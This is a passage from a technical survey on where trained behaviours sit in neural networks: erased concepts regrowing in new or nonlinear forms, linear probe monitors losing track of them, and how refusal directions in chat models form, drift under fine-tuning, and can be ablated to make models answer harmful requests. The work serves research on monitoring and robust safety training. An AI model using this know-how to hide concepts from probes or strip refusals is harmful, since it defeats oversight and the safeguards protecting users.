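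After the base model's query and output weights for these heads were copied into the aligned models, those models followed hints about as often as before, so the change from training did not lie in those weights. The next experiment swapped attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) between the checkpoints before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which had made hints more effective. In two model families, swapping the patterns in six layers just below the first heads that attend to the hinted answer moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to the other's susceptibility to hints.

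The reinforcement learning mostly changed the signals reaching the heads. A map of the heads would still be accurate after such an update, but a monitor reading them would need a new alarm threshold. The effect of the 200 assistant examples is harder to plan for, because nothing in the examples would have given a developer a reason to check these heads.

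## A concept is removed from one direction while training continues

If a concept is removed from the place where a model represents it, and training continues on a task for which the concept is useful, the loss can return to its old level only if the concept reaches the output by another route. Training therefore favours finding such a route, whereas ordinary fine-tuning puts no particular pressure on where a behaviour is represented. In a small enough network, one can work out the new route by hand.

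### Pruned neurons and retraining

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, ran an early version of this experiment on neurons. They fine-tuned three small models to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, and pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero. They then retrained each model on the same task and checked every two epochs which neurons responded to place names.

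The scores below are F1 scores for all types of name. F1 combines the share of names found with the share of answers that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Model and neurons pruned | Before pruning | After pruning | 2 epochs of retraining | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
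| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

Pruning place-name neurons removed nearly all of DistilBERT's ability, but the model regained most of it within two epochs. The last layer's share of place-name neurons fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. The neurons that began responding to place names had often responded to something related before. One neuron in layer 5 had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" before pruning, and afterwards it also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese". Lo and colleagues call such neurons "primed", but warn against drawing a firm link between a neuron's old concept and its new one.

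The speed of the recovery is better established than the concept's new location. Pruning half the neurons removed much more than the concept of places, since DistilBERT's performance collapsed on every type of name. In DistilGPT2, random pruning did more damage than targeted pruning, so the ranking had not found the neurons that the model most needed. The paper's figures for the unpruned DistilGPT2 also conflict, with 26% of the place-name neurons in the last layer in one table and 7% in another. The ranking measures which neurons respond to place names, and only ablating the new ones would have shown whether the recovered ability depended on them.

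A recent experiment on image generation gives clearer evidence that new weights can bring an erased concept back. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares six methods of erasing Van Gogh's style from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers froze the weights of each erased model and trained only a small LoRA adapter on 2,000 images in that style. Within 100 training steps, the erasure rate had fallen below 20% for five of the six methods, including one that fell from 99% to 0%.

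Removing the concept from its original direction matters because a damaged mechanism can otherwise recover in the same place. When Chhabra and colleagues retrained a corrupted GPT-2 Small on correct examples, its name circuit recovered in its old location, which nothing had blocked.

### Why the concept regrows, and where

Fel and colleagues analyse a network with two layers of weights and a deletion between them. An encoder, the matrix $W$, turns the input $x$ into a hidden vector $z = Wx$. A fixed projection $P$ deletes the part of $z$ along the concept's direction $v$, which has unit length, and a head $w$ turns what is left into a prediction:

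$$\hat{y} = w^{\top} P W x, \qquad P = I - vv^{\top}$$

One of the inputs, $x_\bullet$, is the unwanted concept. The network has already learned to use it when the deletion begins, and training continues to update both $W$ and $w$.

Let $\delta$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction. For half the squared error, this is simply the error, $\hat{y} - y$. Raising the entry of $W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ by a small amount raises the prediction by that amount times $(Pw)_i\,x_j$. The slope of the loss for that entry is therefore $\delta\,(Pw)_i\,x_j$. Averaging over the data and taking a step of size $\eta$ downhill gives

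$$\Delta W = -\eta\,(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x]^{\top}$$

The same reasoning for the head gives

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,PW\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x]$$

Both updates have $P$ on the left, and $v^{\top}P = 0$, so neither has any component along $v$. The weights that used to write the concept along $v$ do not change. The projection discards whatever they write, so changing them would not affect the loss.

The column of $W$ that reads the concept, $W_\bullet$, does change:

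$$\Delta W_\bullet = -\eta\,(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x_\bullet]$$

The concept therefore regrows along $Pw$, the part of the head that survives the deletion, which the network already uses for its other inputs. The speed of regrowth depends on $\mathbb{E}[\delta x_\bullet]$, which measures how much the model's error still varies with the concept. This is zero in a fully trained model. Deleting the concept removes its contribution, $\beta_\bullet x_\bullet$, from the prediction, so the error becomes $-\beta_\bullet x_\bullet$. If the concept has unit variance and is independent of the other inputs, $\mathbb{E}[\delta x_\bullet]$ is then $-\beta_\bullet$. The concept therefore returns faster when deleting it does more harm to task performance, and it does not regrow if it was not useful for the task.

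For example, let $y = x_1 + x_2$, where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Let $W$ be the identity matrix and $w = (1, 1)$, so the prediction is exact. We then delete the second coordinate.

- The surviving head is $Pw = (1, 0)$, and the prediction falls to $x_1$.
- The error is $-x_2$, so $\mathbb{E}[\delta x_2] = -1$.
- The column of $W$ that reads $x_2$ was $(0, 1)$. It moves by $(1, 0)$ times the step size, so a step of 0.1 takes it to $(0.1, 1)$.
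- The projection still removes the second coordinate, but the first is now $x_1 + 0.1x_2$. The head sees 0.1 of $x_2$ again.

No other weight changes in this step. After a second step of the same size, the prediction contains about $0.19x_2$. A more exact deletion would not prevent this, because the first step does not depend on any trace of the concept remaining.

The two inputs now share a hidden direction, so a second deletion does more damage than the first. Suppose training continues until the prediction is exact again, and someone then recomputes the direction for $x_2$ and deletes that one instead of the original. By the same equations, the prediction drops from $x_1 + x_2$ to about $0.17x_1$, so a deletion meant to remove only $x_2$ also removes most of the contribution from $x_1$.

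All this assumes that $v$ is the direction along which the model writes the concept. The best direction for detecting a concept can be different, as the earlier example with noise showed. In one of their small networks, Fel and colleagues deleted the direction of a least-squares probe instead, and a new linear probe could still read the concept perfectly. The network's accuracy did not change, so it had nothing to rebuild.

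A short training run may end before the concept has fully returned, especially if other inputs can substitute for it. In a simplified version of the equations, Fel and colleagues consider a concept whose correlation with the remaining features is 0.95. Training first increases the weight on both the concept and those features, then shifts weight from the features back to the concept. If training stops between these two phases, reliance on the concept is at 53% of its original level, although only about 2% of the added loss remains. For an independent concept, the same reduction in loss would bring reliance back to 86%.

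### What the linear model leaves out

The result about frozen weights is weaker for language models, because they have many layers joined by a residual stream. Fel and colleagues show that every block below the deletion receives the same training signal to write the concept along the surviving directions, because the stream carries that signal down unchanged. Only the output matrix of the last block before the deletion has a part that receives no gradient. Earlier blocks can keep changing what they write along $v$, and blocks above the deletion can write the concept there again. In a language model, attention could also bring the concept in from another token. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would gradually shrink even the part that receives no gradient.

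The two-layer model also contains only linear operations, so it cannot represent a concept in a form that a linear probe would miss. This limitation matters when someone recomputes the deleted direction as the concept's direction changes.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at a concept if, and only if, the mean activation is the same with the concept as without it. Equal means are enough because, for the usual (convex) loss functions, a linear classifier's average loss on either group of activations is at least as high as it would be if every activation in the group sat at the group's mean. If both groups had the same mean, the classifier would then give every activation the same output, so its loss can't be lower than that of the best constant guess. The paper's deletion method, also called LEACE,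 makes the means equal with the smallest possible change to the activations. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the part that correlates with the concept, and undoes the rescaling.

Groups with equal means can still differ in how their numbers vary together. Suppose a layer represents the background of a photograph with two numbers, $a$ and $b$. For land, $(a, b)$ is $(1, 1)$ half the time and $(-1, -1)$ the other half. For water, it is $(1, -1)$ half the time and $(-1, 1)$ the other half. Each number averages zero for both backgrounds, so any weighted sum of them does too. But the product $ab$ is always 1 for land and −1 for water, so it identifies the background perfectly. The average of this product within each group is the group's covariance of $a$ and $b$.

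An ordinary network layer can turn this back into a linear signal. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so two neurons can compute an absolute value. The quantity $|a + b| - |a - b|$ is 2 for land and −2 for water, and a linear probe on the next layer could read it.

Fel and colleagues found that training can exploit this kind of code. They built a small residual network with one ReLU block below the deletion and one above it, and recomputed the deleted direction at regular intervals.

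| | Recomputed every 20 steps or more | Recomputed every 10 steps or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the concept's variance a linear probe explains | 90–93% | At most 1.4% |
| Accuracy just after a fresh deletion | About 50% | 80% |
| What happened to the concept | It regrew along a new linear direction | It continued in a nonlinear code |

The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the concept and 65.2% without it. When updates were infrequent, the network had time to relearn the concept in a linear form, and each new deletion also removed part of the other features, as in the worked example. When updates were frequent, the network used the concept almost as fully as before, but in a form that a linear probe could not read. A nonlinear probe explained 99% of the concept's variance. These figures come from a single training run. In another version of the experiment, with five runs, updates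 every 20 steps also produced a nonlinear code, so the interval at which the outcome switches varies between setups.

The nonlinear code partly exists before training, because random ReLU neurons mix their inputs. In untrained networks, a nonlinear probe could explain 94% to 95% of the concept's variance after a linear deletion. Training strengthened this code, and the block above learned to use it. When Fel and colleagues removed that block and left only a linear head, accuracy fell to chance under repeated deletion. So whether a concept that survives in this form can still influence behaviour depends on the later layers.

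### Three outcomes in an image classifier

The same paper tests these ideas by training DINOv2, a vision transformer, to tell landbirds from waterbirds in Waterbirds, a dataset of composite photographs. In the 2,066 training images, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water, so a classifier can tell them apart by the background alone. The test images show both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. Fel and colleagues report accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, which was 51.6% after ordinary training.

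The background direction was the difference of means between pictures of the same birds on water and on land. Most runs kept this direction and penalised the classifier for relying on it, though a very strong penalty has much the same effect as deleting it. A frozen probe for the background could stop working for three reasons, which the monitoring levels distinguish.

| Outcome | Frozen linear probe (L1) | Refitted linear probe (L2) | Nonlinear probe (L3) |
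|---|---|---|---|
| Drift: the concept moves to another direction | May fail | Works | Works |
| Erasure: the layer stops representing the concept | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Nonlinear encoding: the concept remains only in a form that linear probes miss | Fails | Fails | Works |

Without a penalty, the background direction barely moved during training. When Fel and colleagues penalised the original direction throughout training, worst-group accuracy rose, but the background representation moved to a direction the penalty did not cover. The linear model predicts this relocation within a layer.

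The remedy was to recompute the direction regularly, every 100 steps in most runs. Each update sharply reduced the classifier's reliance on the background, but the reliance then began to grow back. With updates every 50 steps, it grew back only slightly, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95% after the first update and stayed there. With 5,000 steps between updates, reliance built up again each time, and accuracy dropped further after each correction. How often the direction must be recomputed depends on the learning rate and on how much the penalty hurts task performance, because both set how fast the reliance grows back.

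The shared direction in the worked example also has a counterpart here. In DINOv2 under LEACE, the cosine between the background direction and the bird direction rose from 0.04 to 0.39 during training, where 0 means the directions are perpendicular and 1 means they are identical. But in a language model trained against sycophancy, the corresponding cosines stayed below 0.1. Refitted linear probes also kept working in the paper's experiments on reward hacking and harmful answers, which come up again under training against a probe.

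**Erasure.** Whether the encoder went on representing the background depended on the formula for the penalty. The simplest version, called Gradient, penalises the square of

$$\nabla s(z) \cdot v$$

where $s$ is the classifier's score. This measures how quickly the score changes as the activation moves along $v$. At the last layer, this penalty left the frozen probe with an AUROC near 1. Another version, Gradient × Input, penalises the square of

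$$(\nabla s(z) \cdot v)\,(z \cdot v)$$

The second factor measures how far the activation already lies along $v$. The product is zero if the score doesn't depend on the background, or if the encoder no longer represents the background along $v$. The second happened when DINOv2 was trained, and the average activations for land and water backgrounds merged within each class of bird.

Fel and colleagues confirmed the cause by blocking the part of the training signal that passes through the second factor. The background then stayed as readable as it was after ordinary training. When they gradually restored that part of the signal, the frozen probe failed abruptly past a critical strength, which was lower for stronger penalties.

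Erasure was sometimes only partial, though. In one set of Gradient × Input runs, the frozen probe fell to near chance, while refitted linear and nonlinear probes both fell from 0.98 to 0.84. This drop shows a real loss of information, but the refitted probes still did far better than chance. The outcome also varied with the network and the layer. In ResNet-50, an older type of vision network, the background remained linearly readable under the same penalty. When the researchers applied the penalties at layer 9 of DINOv2 instead of the last layer, the frozen probe stayed at 0.98 or above under every penalty.

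**Nonlinear encoding.** Applying LEACE at layer 9 gave a different result. On the activations just after the deletion, the frozen linear probe had an AUROC of 0.44 and the refitted one 0.59, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. The land and water activations now had the same mean but still had different covariances. Both linear probes worked again within two layers, so a refitted probe at a later layer (L4) would also have found the background.

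A nonlinear probe had also scored above 0.98 before the deletion, so much of the nonlinear information was probably there from the start, as in the untrained networks. The experiment clearly shows that information about the background survived and that later layers could recover it, but it is weaker evidence that training moved this information into the covariances.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why linear probes can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the two groups have equal means. AUROC depends on how scores rank, and two groups with the same mean can rank differently. For example, if every land image scores 0, while three quarters of the water images score −1 and the rest score 3, both groups average 0. But a water image outscores a land image only a quarter of the time, so the AUROC is 0.25. In addition, LEACE equalises the means only on the data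 used to fit it, so small differences can remain on new images.

Equal means across a whole dataset can also hide differences within parts of it. He et al. applied LEACE to representations of chest X-rays to remove information about whether a chest tube was present, which was strongly associated with a collapsed lung. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect the tube. They prove that if the concept and the task are associated, no linear method can remove the concept both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping any linear signal for the task.

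Where a monitor reads the activations also matters. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at DINOv2's last layer, refitting it at every training step, and placed their probes just before the deletion. Refitted probes stayed above 0.96 there, and the original direction stayed above 0.94. Although the concept had partly moved away from the original direction, that direction still detected it better than a newly computed difference of means, which had fallen to 0.87.

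## How safety training forms the refusal direction, and how later fine-tuning shifts it

Fel and colleagues trained their image classifiers against a direction the networks already had. In language models, researchers have studied the refusal direction most. Safety training largely creates this direction, since models refuse few requests after pretraining alone. Refusal is therefore a good case for studying how training determines where a behaviour sits in a model, and whether later training for another purpose moves it.

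### One direction in 13 chat models

The best-known result comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 openly available chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer $l$ and at every token $i$ of the fixed text that separates the user's message from the answer, where the model has read the whole request but has not begun its answer. The difference of means is $r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$, where $\mu_i^{(l)}$ is the average activation on the harmful instructions and $\nu_i^{(l)}$ is the average on the harmless ones.

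This gives one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on separate validation prompts and kept the one that did best. Removing it had to stop refusals, adding it had to cause them, and the model's other behaviour had to stay much the same.

They then ran two causal tests on new prompts. To test whether refusal depends on the direction, they ablated it at every layer and token. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests now refused far fewer. To test whether the direction is sufficient for refusal, they added it at a single layer, and the models began to refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

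The tests show that this direction matters in all 13 models, but not that it is the only one that does. The selection step would have picked a single direction even if several candidates had worked.

### Cones, and different kinds of refusal

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find other refusal directions. They froze the model and trained a vector so that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, while ablating it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its responses to harmless ones. The trained vector had fewer side effects than the difference of means. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, ablating the difference of means lowered Gemma 2 2B's score from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the trained vector lowered it only to 51.4. Across seven models, the drop in score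 was about 40% smaller on average with the trained vector. The difference of means therefore seems to capture more than refusal.

The same method can search for a whole region of directions. Take $N$ perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ and consider every mixture

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0$$

that isn't zero. These mixtures form a cone. With two vectors, it is a quarter of a plane. Wollschläger and colleagues trained the vectors so that all the mixtures would control refusal, and found cones of several dimensions. They ruled out negative weights because subtracting one refusal vector from another could cancel the effect.

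Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. If a later layer uses the activation along $b_1$ to compute an output along $b_2$, ablating $b_1$ also changes the activation along $b_2$. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also searched for directions that stay unaffected by ablating the others, and found more than one that controlled refusal.

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, while others left out information the model needed, asked for something it cannot do, or treated it as a person with a body. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety and content policy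 were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

However, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. As the strength rose, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal. The cosines between the directions help explain this. If two unit directions have a cosine of 0.5, adding 10 units of one also adds 5 units along the other, so a strong push along any direction also pushes along whatever they share. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to identify a candidate for the shared part, a core of features active across many kinds of refusal. They also found features specific to one kind.

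Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. When the safety direction was removed, safety refusals fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusal much more broadly. A direction computed only from harmful and harmless requests therefore mainly captures safety refusals.

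The low cosines are uncertain evidence of separate mechanisms. Joad and colleagues computed each average from as few as 32 prompts, and the resulting direction also reflects the prompts' topics. Two kinds of refusal could share one mechanism and still have different directions because one set of prompts concerns crime and the other concerns missing details. The ablation results are better evidence of more than one mechanism.

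### Why training concentrates refusal

Safety refusals depend heavily on one direction in the model's activations, even though they cover everything from fraud to weapons. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) proposes that the training data causes this. Many refusals open with the same words, such as "I'm sorry", so training pushes the activations the same way on every harmful prompt.

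Labunets measures concentration with stable rank. Collect one vector per harmful prompt, its activation minus the average harmless activation, and stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix $M$. The average row is exactly the refusal direction. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ give the overall size of the rows along successive perpendicular axes, and

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

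The stable rank is 1 if all the rows are parallel, because only $\sigma_1$ is then above zero, and 4 if the rows divide evenly among four perpendicular directions. In the finished version of OLMo-2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the stable rank for sets of 60 harmful prompts was between about 1 and 3.

The argument starts with the loss on the first token of a refusal. Let $h$ be the last layer's activation, $w_k$ the output weights of token $k$, and $p_k$ the probability the model gives that token. The logit of token $k$ is $w_k \cdot h$ plus a constant. If the training answer begins with token $r$, the loss is $-\log p_r$, and its slope with respect to $h$ is

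$$\nabla_h = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_r$$

A step against this gradient moves $h$ towards $w_r$ and away from the average of all tokens' output weights, weighted by each token's current probability. If every refusal begins with "I", then $w_r$ is the same in every example and the gradients differ only in the weighted average. They therefore point in similar directions unless that average cancels $w_r$.

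A lemma makes this exact for the targets. Let $E$ be a matrix with one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary, where each row has a 1 in the column of its opening token and zeros elsewhere. Let $c_k$ be the number of refusals that open with token $k$, out of $N$ in total. Two different columns never have a 1 in the same row, so $E^{\top}E$ is a diagonal matrix with the counts $c_k$ on its diagonal. The squared singular values are therefore the counts themselves, which add up to $N$, and

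$$\mathrm{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $f_k = c_k / N$ is the frequency of token $k$. The stable rank of the first-token targets equals one over the largest token frequency.

| Opening tokens of 100 refusals | Largest frequency | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1.00 | 1 |
| Four openings, split 40/30/20/10 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Four openings, 25 each | 0.25 | 4 |

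Adding rare openings barely raises the stable rank. If 90 of 100 refusals open with "I" and the other ten each open differently, there are 11 openings, but the stable rank is only about 1.1.

### From targets to activations

The lemma concerns only the training targets. Their pattern still has to pass through the output weights and back through the layers before it can shape the activations where refusal takes place. Labunets proves a limit for an idealised case in which the gradients $G$ at one layer turn into those at the layer below through the same matrix $B$ for every prompt. If $\kappa$ is the ratio of $B$'s largest stretch to its smallest, then

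$$\frac{\mathrm{sr}(G)}{\kappa^2} \le \mathrm{sr}(GB) \le \kappa^2\,\mathrm{sr}(G)$$

With $\kappa = 2$, for example, the stable rank can change by at most a factor of four. Real transformers don't meet the condition, because attention makes the matrix different for each prompt, so we have to check empirically how their stable rank behaves.

Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with target refusals that had between 1 and 16 different openings and computed the gradients without updating the model. More openings generally gave gradients with a higher stable rank. The stable rank roughly doubled from layer 15, the last layer, to layer 7, where ablation works well, in each of nine settings. The ratio between the stable rank of the targets and that at layer 7 varied more, from 0.5 to 1.9.

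Another experiment tested whether training steps move activations along the refusal direction. For each harmful prompt, Labunets took one tiny training step towards a chosen answer, recorded how the activation moved, and restored the weights. At layer 7, steps towards a refusal moved the average activation along the refusal direction, while steps towards a compliant answer or random English words moved it the opposite way. The movements from steps towards a refusal also had about the same stable rank as the refusal activations.

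This fits the proposed account, but Labunets took the steps on the finished model, which already refused, rather than on one still learning to refuse. The average movement also matched better than the other main axes of movement, which at layer 7 depended more on the dataset than on whether the answer was a refusal.

### The OLMo-2 checkpoints

The Allen Institute released five versions of OLMo-2 1B: the base model, one version each after supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, and the final model. Labunets tested each on 60 harmful prompts. The base model refused few of them, and ablating its estimated refusal direction made almost no difference. All four later versions refused nearly every prompt.

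A working refusal direction was present after supervised fine-tuning. It was closely aligned with the final model's direction and had a similar stable rank, but ablating it reduced refusals much less than in the three later versions. The later stages seem to have changed the direction little, while refusal came to depend on it more. Because the stages differ in data, objective and number of updates, we can't tell from this comparison which of these made the difference.

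### Fine-tuning with 1 to 16 openings

Labunets then varied the number of different openings. Each training set paired the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, which the model had been willing to answer, with refusals. The sets used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, spread as evenly as possible across the refusals. The lemma gives stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3 for the targets. Labunets fine-tuned a separate copy of the final OLMo-2 model on each set and stopped at the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions, so the copies could be compared at similar refusal rates.

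Training with more openings raised the stable rank of the activations, mostly in the middle and later layers. Ablating a single direction then removed fewer refusals, so refusal had become more distributed. Labunets followed two of the runs for longer. At most, ablation lowered the refusal rate by 55 percentage points in the run with 8 openings and by 37.5 in the run with 16. The effect shrank in both runs as training continued. The number of openings was fixed within each run, so it can't explain this decline.

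All these results come from one small model (1 billion parameters) and small sets of English prompts. Labunets also tested ablation on the same prompts used to compute each direction, which may overstate how well ablation works on new prompts. The model could already refuse harmful requests before it saw the chemistry questions, so the new refusals may have built on an existing mechanism. The derivation covers only the first token and only supervised fine-tuning, though most chat models also go through preference training or reinforcement learning. The first-token account is the clearest explanation so far for the concentration, and the experiment with 1 to 16 openings supports it, but researchers need to repeat that experiment on larger models before treating it as the general cause.

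Work on larger models suggests that other features of the training answers also affect the refusal direction. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to teach the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether the request is harmful, and ORPO, a form of preference training. In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from fine-tuning on answers with reasoning.

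In Llama and Qwen, the length of the refusal direction, relative to the activations, peaked between layers 22 and 30 after ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO. After training with reasoning, it rose gradually through the network. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning distributes refusal instead of concentrating it. This would be a spread across layers, whereas stable rank measures the spread across directions within one layer. The length of a direction is weak evidence of which layers cause refusal, and their activation patching found the largest effects in late layers with every training method. The comparison with ORPO is less controlled than the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, because the ORPO runs used a different set of prompts.

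### What carries over from the base model

If safety training creates the refusal direction, a direction measured before that training should be of little use afterwards. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, for both the refusal direction and the truthfulness direction, which separates true statements from false ones.

Du and colleagues found that truthfulness probes trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B also worked well on Meta's Instruct version without retraining. On six sets of statements, their accuracy ranged from 2.3 points below to 3.8 points above that of probes trained on the Instruct model. Adding the base model's truthfulness direction to the Instruct model also flipped its true-or-false answers about as well as adding the Instruct model's own direction.

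The refusal experiments used directions from three models, and each direction was either removed from the Instruct model or added to it. One of the three models was Tulu 3 SFT, which the Tulu 3 project trained from the same base model, separately from Instruct, using only supervised fine-tuning.

| Direction used on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
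|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct's own | 1% | 100% |
| From Tulu 3 SFT | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

Du and colleagues found that the base model refused just 21% of the harmful requests, and that removing its own refusal direction lowered this only to 17%. They conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, but these results look more like a new direction forming than an old one moving.

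The transfer from Tulu 3 SFT is more surprising, because two separate rounds of training from the same base model produced partly interchangeable refusal directions. The base model may therefore limit where training can place refusal, even though it contains little refusal itself.

Tulu 3 SFT also resembles the early OLMo-2 checkpoint. It refused 99% of harmful requests, and still refused 79% after Du and colleagues removed its own refusal direction. In two model families, supervised fine-tuning alone produced reliable refusal that depended only partly on a single direction. Adding the base model's refusal direction to Tulu 3 SFT made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing that direction did not affect its refusal of harmful ones. Adding a direction can therefore cause refusal even if the model's refusals don't normally depend on it.

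### A weaker signal or a different direction

A developer who fine-tunes a chat model starts with a refusal direction already in place. Harmful prompts may then produce less activation along that direction, or the direction that controls refusal may itself change. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, measure the two separately. Let the columns of $B_0$ be the $k$ perpendicular unit vectors of the refusal cone in the original model. An anchored analysis keeps this cone fixed and measures how far a new activation $h$ extends into the space those vectors span:

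$$\lVert B_0^{\top} h \rVert$$

A comparative analysis finds a new cone, $B_t$, in the fine-tuned model and calculates

$$\text{drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^{\top} B_t \rVert_*$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Drift is 0 if the two sets of vectors span the same space and 1 if the spaces are perpendicular. For a single direction, it is 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine.

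Suppose a layer has two numbers, harmless prompts average $(0, 0)$, and harmful prompts average $(4, 0)$. These are two possible results of fine-tuning:

| | Average on harmful prompts | Reading along the old direction | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Weaker signal | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Rotated direction | (2, 3.46) | 2 | 0.5 |

The anchored reading, which is measured along the old direction, falls by half if the model responds half as strongly to harmful prompts. It also falls by half if the model responds as strongly as before but along a direction 60 degrees from the old one. A developer who checked only the old direction couldn't tell which had happened.

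Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples, once with LoRA and once with a method that edits activations and leaves the weights frozen. Activation within the old cone fell steadily while the new cone drifted further from it, and the model complied with more harmful requests. After the LoRA run, it refused only 25% to 31% of the prompts in three safety tests.

The drift measurements need a baseline, as comparisons of circuits do, because Wollschläger and colleagues' search starts from random vectors and may find different cones in the same model. Training on harmful examples also directly counteracts refusal, so this experiment provides little evidence about routine updates on harmless data.

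### Drift under harmless fine-tuning

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published. Three versions of Llama-3.2-1B built for coding or function calling scored between 1 and 6 points lower on safety than the original chat model, while another version, Vikhr-Instruct, scored about 6 points higher. These scores measure behaviour, so they don't show whether the refusal direction has moved.

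In a controlled experiment, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026, *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*) measured both safety and the refusal direction. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They used rank-16 LoRA adapters and tried all six orders. In every order, both models complied with more harmful requests after training than before, and much of the variation depended on which task came last.

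In other runs, they mixed 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task and used them in two ways. One, which they call exposure, trained the model on written refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. The other, distillation, trained it to keep the original model's logits on the same examples. On Mistral-7B, the results relative to the original model were:

| Use of the safety examples | Harmful compliance | Refusal of harmless requests that look harmful | Refusal direction |
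|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 51.1 points lower | 53.4 points higher | Rotated more |
| Distillation | 5.4 points lower | 5.1 points higher | Rotated less |

The refusal direction had rotated further from the original in the version that complied least with harmful requests, so a large rotation did not mean that refusal had weakened. Much of that version's extra refusal was indiscriminate, though, so it wasn't simply the better model. Distillation kept the direction closer to the original because it trained the model to behave as it had before, including in the cases where the original model had complied.

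Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also recomputed the direction after each task and ablated the new one. In Llama-3-8B trained with exposure, most refusals survived, so the model was refusing through something other than the direction the usual method finds in its updated activations. They measured the direction only at layer 12 and one token position, so refusal may have spread over several directions there or moved to a layer or token they did not measure. Repeating the search over all layers and tokens, as Arditi and colleagues did on the original models, would help separate these explanations.

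## Training a model to refuse without depending on one direction

If an open model's refusals depend on one direction, anyone with the weights can disable them by removing that direction. The developer has no separate filter on that person's computer as a backup. Several groups have therefore fine-tuned models to keep refusing after the direction is removed. Unlike fine-tuning on code or German summaries, this training acts directly on the location where refusal was mapped.

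To find out where refusal went, researchers can separately ablate the old direction, found in the original model, and a new one, estimated again in the trained model. If refusal survives ablating the old direction but not the new one, it has moved. If it survives both ablations, there are several possible explanations that are easy to confuse.

### Adversarial noise in the activations

Latent adversarial training adds a disturbance $\delta$ to the activations $h$ at one layer. Each training step looks for the disturbance that raises the loss most, then updates the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss in spite of it:

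$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}(\theta,\, h + \delta)$$

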